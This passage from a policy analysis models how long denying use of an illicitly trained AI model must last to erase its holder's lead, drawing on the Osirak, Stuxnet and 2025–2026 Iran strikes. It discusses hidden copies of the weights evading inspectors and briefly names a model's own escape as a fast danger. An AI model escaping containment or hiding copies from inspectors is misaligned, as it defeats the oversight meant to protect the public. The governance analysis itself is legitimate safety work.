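If s is at least as high as v, the lead stops shrinking when the holder gets the model back, so only a delay that uses up the whole lead is long enough. That takes L/v months, which is six at the ordinary pace and 12 at half pace. Even then, a holder that is faster because it has more chips could pull ahead again.

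A shorter delay is enough to stop an operation that needs a large lead. If a hacking campaign requires a three-month lead, compliant states advancing at the ordinary pace need to deny use for only three months to stop it.

### How much do errors in L and c matter?

With v = 1 and s = 0.5, a four-month delay changes the outcome only if the holder needs between four and 12 months to reach its goal. A holder that needs three months succeeds with or without the delay, and one that needs 15 months fails either way. Producing weapons in existing factories might fall in the four-to-12-month range. Stealing files would usually take less time, and building new factories would take more.

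Rearranging the formula gives (L − c × (v − s))/v as the shortest delay that passes the test. The next table uses the same two paces, with leads that cover the four to eight months trailing developers usually need to match a frontier model.

| Conversion time (c) | Delay needed if L = 4 | If L = 6 | If L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.5 months | 5.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 4.5 months | 6.5 months |
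| 6 months | 1 month | 3 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | none | none | 2 months |

Suppose officials believe that the lead (L) and the time the holder needs to convert it (c) are both six months, and they keep the model out of use for slightly more than three. If the lead was really eight months, the holder still has almost ten months of advantage and needs only six. If the lead was six months but the holder needs only three to convert it, the holder still has almost six months of advantage.

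A one-month error in the lead, L, matters more than a one-month error in the conversion time, c, because an extra month of lead requires another month of delay, while a conversion time one month shorter requires only another half month. But officials are likely to misjudge c by much more. Measurements narrow the lead to within several months, whereas plausible conversion times run from days to many years. A cautious official would therefore plan for whichever intolerable goal could be achieved fastest. If that is a theft that takes a week, the delay has to last nearly the full six months.

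### What if containment is incomplete?

If the holder has another copy running on chips that inspectors haven't found, d is zero whatever happened at the site they shut down. Attacks on nuclear programmes have the same weakness. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) point out that attackers can't target a secret site. They attribute the limited success of the 1991 bombing of Iraq's nuclear plants partly to the attackers not knowing which plants existed or where they were.

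Weights are far easier to hide than a nuclear plant. If there are ten copies and inspectors have an independent 95% chance of finding each one, they have only a 60% chance of finding them all. The Belfer Center brief warns that attacks can drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. If compliant states wrongly thought the model was gone, they would have little reason to end their pause, which would preserve the lead of whoever held the missed copy.

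A hidden copy on a few chips can do only a little work. If output is proportional to computing power, a holder with 1% of its former chips could do about as much in four months as it once could in a day, and a holder with 10% could do about 12 days' worth. Neither would do much to rearm a country, but either might be enough to steal one well-chosen archive.

The holder's researchers can also keep working while the model is out of use. They can read other people's papers, experiment on open-weight models and write better tools to use once they get the illicit model back. If they advance at a quarter of the ordinary pace during a four-month delay, the lead falls to three months instead of two, and the remaining advantage lasts six months instead of four. If they advance at half the ordinary pace, as they do with the model, rivals catch up in month 12, the same as without containment.

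Preparation during the delay can also shorten the conversion time. Suppose a plan takes six months, but three of those go to hiring people, choosing targets and adapting factories, which don't require the model. The holder can do that work while it waits, and then needs to use the model for only three months. The delay required rises from 3 months to 4.5.

All of this assumes that containment begins on the day training ends. Suppose instead that compliant states have paused, take three months to detect the model and need another two to restart. The holder uses the model from the first day at s = 0.5, so its lead grows to 7.5 months before inspectors shut the model down. If the shutdown lasts four months, compliant states spend the first two restarting and the last two catching up. This reduces the lead to 5.5 months, which gives the holder another 11 months of advantage. The holder has also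 already had three months of use, and it keeps whatever it stole or built in that time.

Inspectors might not know about those three months. If they can't find out when the holder first used the model, they can't tell whether they stopped its use in time.

### Osirak

Governments have tried for decades to delay other countries' nuclear programmes, and experts still disagree about how much time those efforts gained. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq and that had not yet begun operating.

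In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter argues against the view that the Osiraq raid was a success, but first presents the case for it. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, argued that it kept Iraq from having a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, sanctions and inspections stopped Iraq from building one.

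The length of this delay depends on how soon Osirak could otherwise have produced a bomb. Even the most sophisticated design needs about 5 kg of plutonium. Israel estimated that the reactor could make 8 kg a year, France 4, Iraq 2 and the CIA 1, so making enough for one bomb would have taken between about eight months and five years. Reiter doubts that Iraq could have done it at all. Iraqi staff would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times in front of French technicians, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

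The raid may even have increased the danger. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded from new Iraqi sources that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that hadn't existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later the country was on the threshold of a bomb. Reiter, however, writes that Saddam Hussein had ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. Both accounts could be right if that order had achieved little, and the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* describes the programme as disorganised and drifting just before the raid.

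The opposing view is that the delay lasted much longer than anyone could have predicted from the damage. In *The Begin Doctrine* (2018), published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Amos Yadlin acknowledges the argument that destroying a reactor sets a determined government back by only a few years. But Iraq never rebuilt, and neither did Syria after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, because wars changed both governments' priorities and used up their resources. Iraq also lost its supplier because of the raid. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that France refused to help the Iraqi programme afterwards.

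Both sides have a point, but Yadlin's argument is hard to turn into a policy because nobody in 1981 could have planned on Saddam invading Kuwait nine years later. Without that invasion, Iraq might have had a bomb by the mid-1990s, according to the Arms Control Association article. The article also reports that the 1991 bombing missed large parts of the programme, which inspectors on the ground had to destroy. A longer delay allows more time for both helpful and harmful events.

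If containment made the holder of an illicit model more determined, as the raid apparently made Saddam, the holder's pace, s, could rise. In the worked example, a four-month delay cuts the remaining advantage from 12 months to four. To get back to 12, the holder would have to raise s from 0.5 to about 0.83. That is a large increase for a holder that has just lost its main site, so provocation alone probably wouldn't cancel out the delay.

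### Stuxnet

Sabotage caused a smaller delay and led to a similar argument. The computer worm Stuxnet apparently damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010, more than ordinary breakdowns would explain. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) reported that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell below 4,000 around that time and was back to about 6,000 by late 2010 or early 2011.

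That looks like a loss of roughly a year. The US government estimated that its sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's progress towards a weapon by 18 months to two years, which other experts thought was too high. According to the Arms Control Association article, such cyberattacks cause delays of only months. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considers the evidence inconclusive and thinks the worm may even have helped Iran overall.

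The estimates differ partly because damage to machines doesn't necessarily mean a matching loss of enriched uranium. According to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on*, Stuxnet delayed the plant's expansion but didn't stop Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium. Albright and Stricker judged in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had largely recovered by 2011. The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, and suggests that the attacks spurred Iran to produce more.

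Inspectors who disabled half of a holder's chips could also be wrong to count that as half a success, because the holder could move its most important work to the remaining chips and put off everything else.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Within two weeks, published estimates of how long this had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from several months to many years. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes much of the confusion to people answering different questions. To restore the whole programme, Iran would have to rebuild laboratories, weapons workshops and more than a hundred linked sets of centrifuges, but it could make a single bomb much sooner from uranium it had already enriched.

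A second analysis, CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, estimates how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The estimate depends mainly on whether Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium survived. American government analysts seem to have expected Iran to repair the bombed sites, while Israeli government analysts seem to have expected it to move to new ones.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June 2026, Ben-Yishai wrote in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* that Iran's nuclear programme had been set back three to five years, though the uranium was still there.

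| Estimate from | What it measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked in June 2025 | Setback to the programme | Several months |
| James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, 2025 | Time Iran would need to build a weapon | A year |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, 2025 | Setback to Iran's ability to develop weapons | "Many years" |
| CSIS, if the uranium survived | Time to enrich enough for one weapon | 1 to 3 months |
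| CSIS, if Iran lost the uranium | Time to enrich enough for one weapon | At least 6 to 12 months |
| Ben-Yishai, June 2026 | Delay to the programme | 3 to 5 years |

The question is still unsettled. On 8 June 2026, Murphy reported in *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (2026) that Iran still hadn't told the International Atomic Energy Agency what had happened to the sites bombed a year earlier, or to the uranium stored there. In August, Jakes reported in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* (2026) that officials and experts thought the war might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. Iran apparently still had enough near-weapons-grade uranium for as many as ten bombs. Ynet gives the same figure in *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

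In September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described new alarm about a site about 100 metres underground at Pickaxe Mountain. In November, Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026) reported that the nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai believed the strikes had caused a significant delay, but that Iran could still rebuild.

The strikes on Iran have so far failed one of the three tests, the non-use test. The nuclear version of that test is ensuring that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, which *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) lists among President Trump's aims. Iran has no known bomb, but it appears to have kept the material for one.

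The 2025 strikes did little better on the purpose test. CSIS advised at the time against attacking again immediately, because the delay left room for negotiations. It predicted another war if those failed. The second campaign began eight months later. Negotiators reached a preliminary peace deal by mid-June 2026, but inspectors still couldn't visit the most sensitive sites in August. If the holder of an illicit model were as stubborn, four months of talks would probably not be enough.

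### Why weights are not like centrifuges

Chips are the closest equivalent of centrifuges. They are expensive and slow to replace, so destroying them delays the holder, and suppliers can refuse to sell more. Weights are more like enriched uranium, because they are what the machinery produces, but they are much harder to contain. Inspectors can weigh a stock of uranium and work out whether any is missing, but they can't tell from one copy of the weights how many others exist.

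Yadlin warned that governments can disperse and hide centrifuges more easily than reactors. Model weights are even easier to disperse and hide. The Belfer Center brief also predicts that countries with advanced nuclear programmes will recover from an attack faster than beginners. Whoever holds a finished model is an extreme case of this, because they can resume work as soon as they have enough chips, without repeating the training.

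In another way, delay is worth more against a model than against a bomb. A bomb that Iran finished in 2031 would be about as destructive as one it finished in 2026, whatever other countries had invented. A model from 2026 would be far behind the frontier by 2031 if everyone else kept improving theirs. The expiry test therefore has no good nuclear equivalent. Those who delay an illicit model can make it obsolete by improving their own, whereas those who delay a nuclear programme have to hope that the government changes its mind, loses a war or agrees to inspections.

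### The case that months are enough

The argument for accepting a delay of months rests on four premises: compliant states are advancing at close to the ordinary pace, and faster than the holder; the lead is at most about eight months; the feared use needs many chips for many months, as a military build-up would; and inspectors can find and disable large clusters, even if they miss small ones.

If all four are true, a hidden copy on a few dozen chips is a nuisance but not a disaster, and the holder loses more than a month of advantage for each month of denial. The months don't have to be consecutive, so inspectors can repeat short disruptions instead of achieving a long one. With L = 6, v = 1 and s = 0.5, a four-month shutdown leaves a two-month lead. If the holder then gets one month of use before inspectors shut it down again, the lead falls to 1.5 months, and another six weeks of denial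 removes it.

Supporters can add that the first premise may be too cautious. If compliant states are allowed to use AI in their own research and it doubles the ordinary pace, as it may have at Anthropic, they would close a six-month lead in three months.

### The case that months are not enough

The argument against counting a delay of months as success needs fewer premises, because any one of three could be enough. The compliant states may have paused completely, so the model's lead doesn't shrink during the delay. The feared use may take only days, as a theft of secrets or an escape by the model might. Or the holder may have a second copy of the model and enough chips to use that copy as it wants.

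An effective agreement makes the first of these more likely because it holds back the compliant states. If those states refuse to restart, they can't rely at all on the model's advantage expiring, and they need a specific use for the extra months, such as finding the remaining copies.

Better algorithms also make it cheaper each year for the next violator to train an illicit model. If these premises hold, blocking a model's use for four months postpones the danger by four months, and inspectors then have to stop the same model again while watching for a second one.
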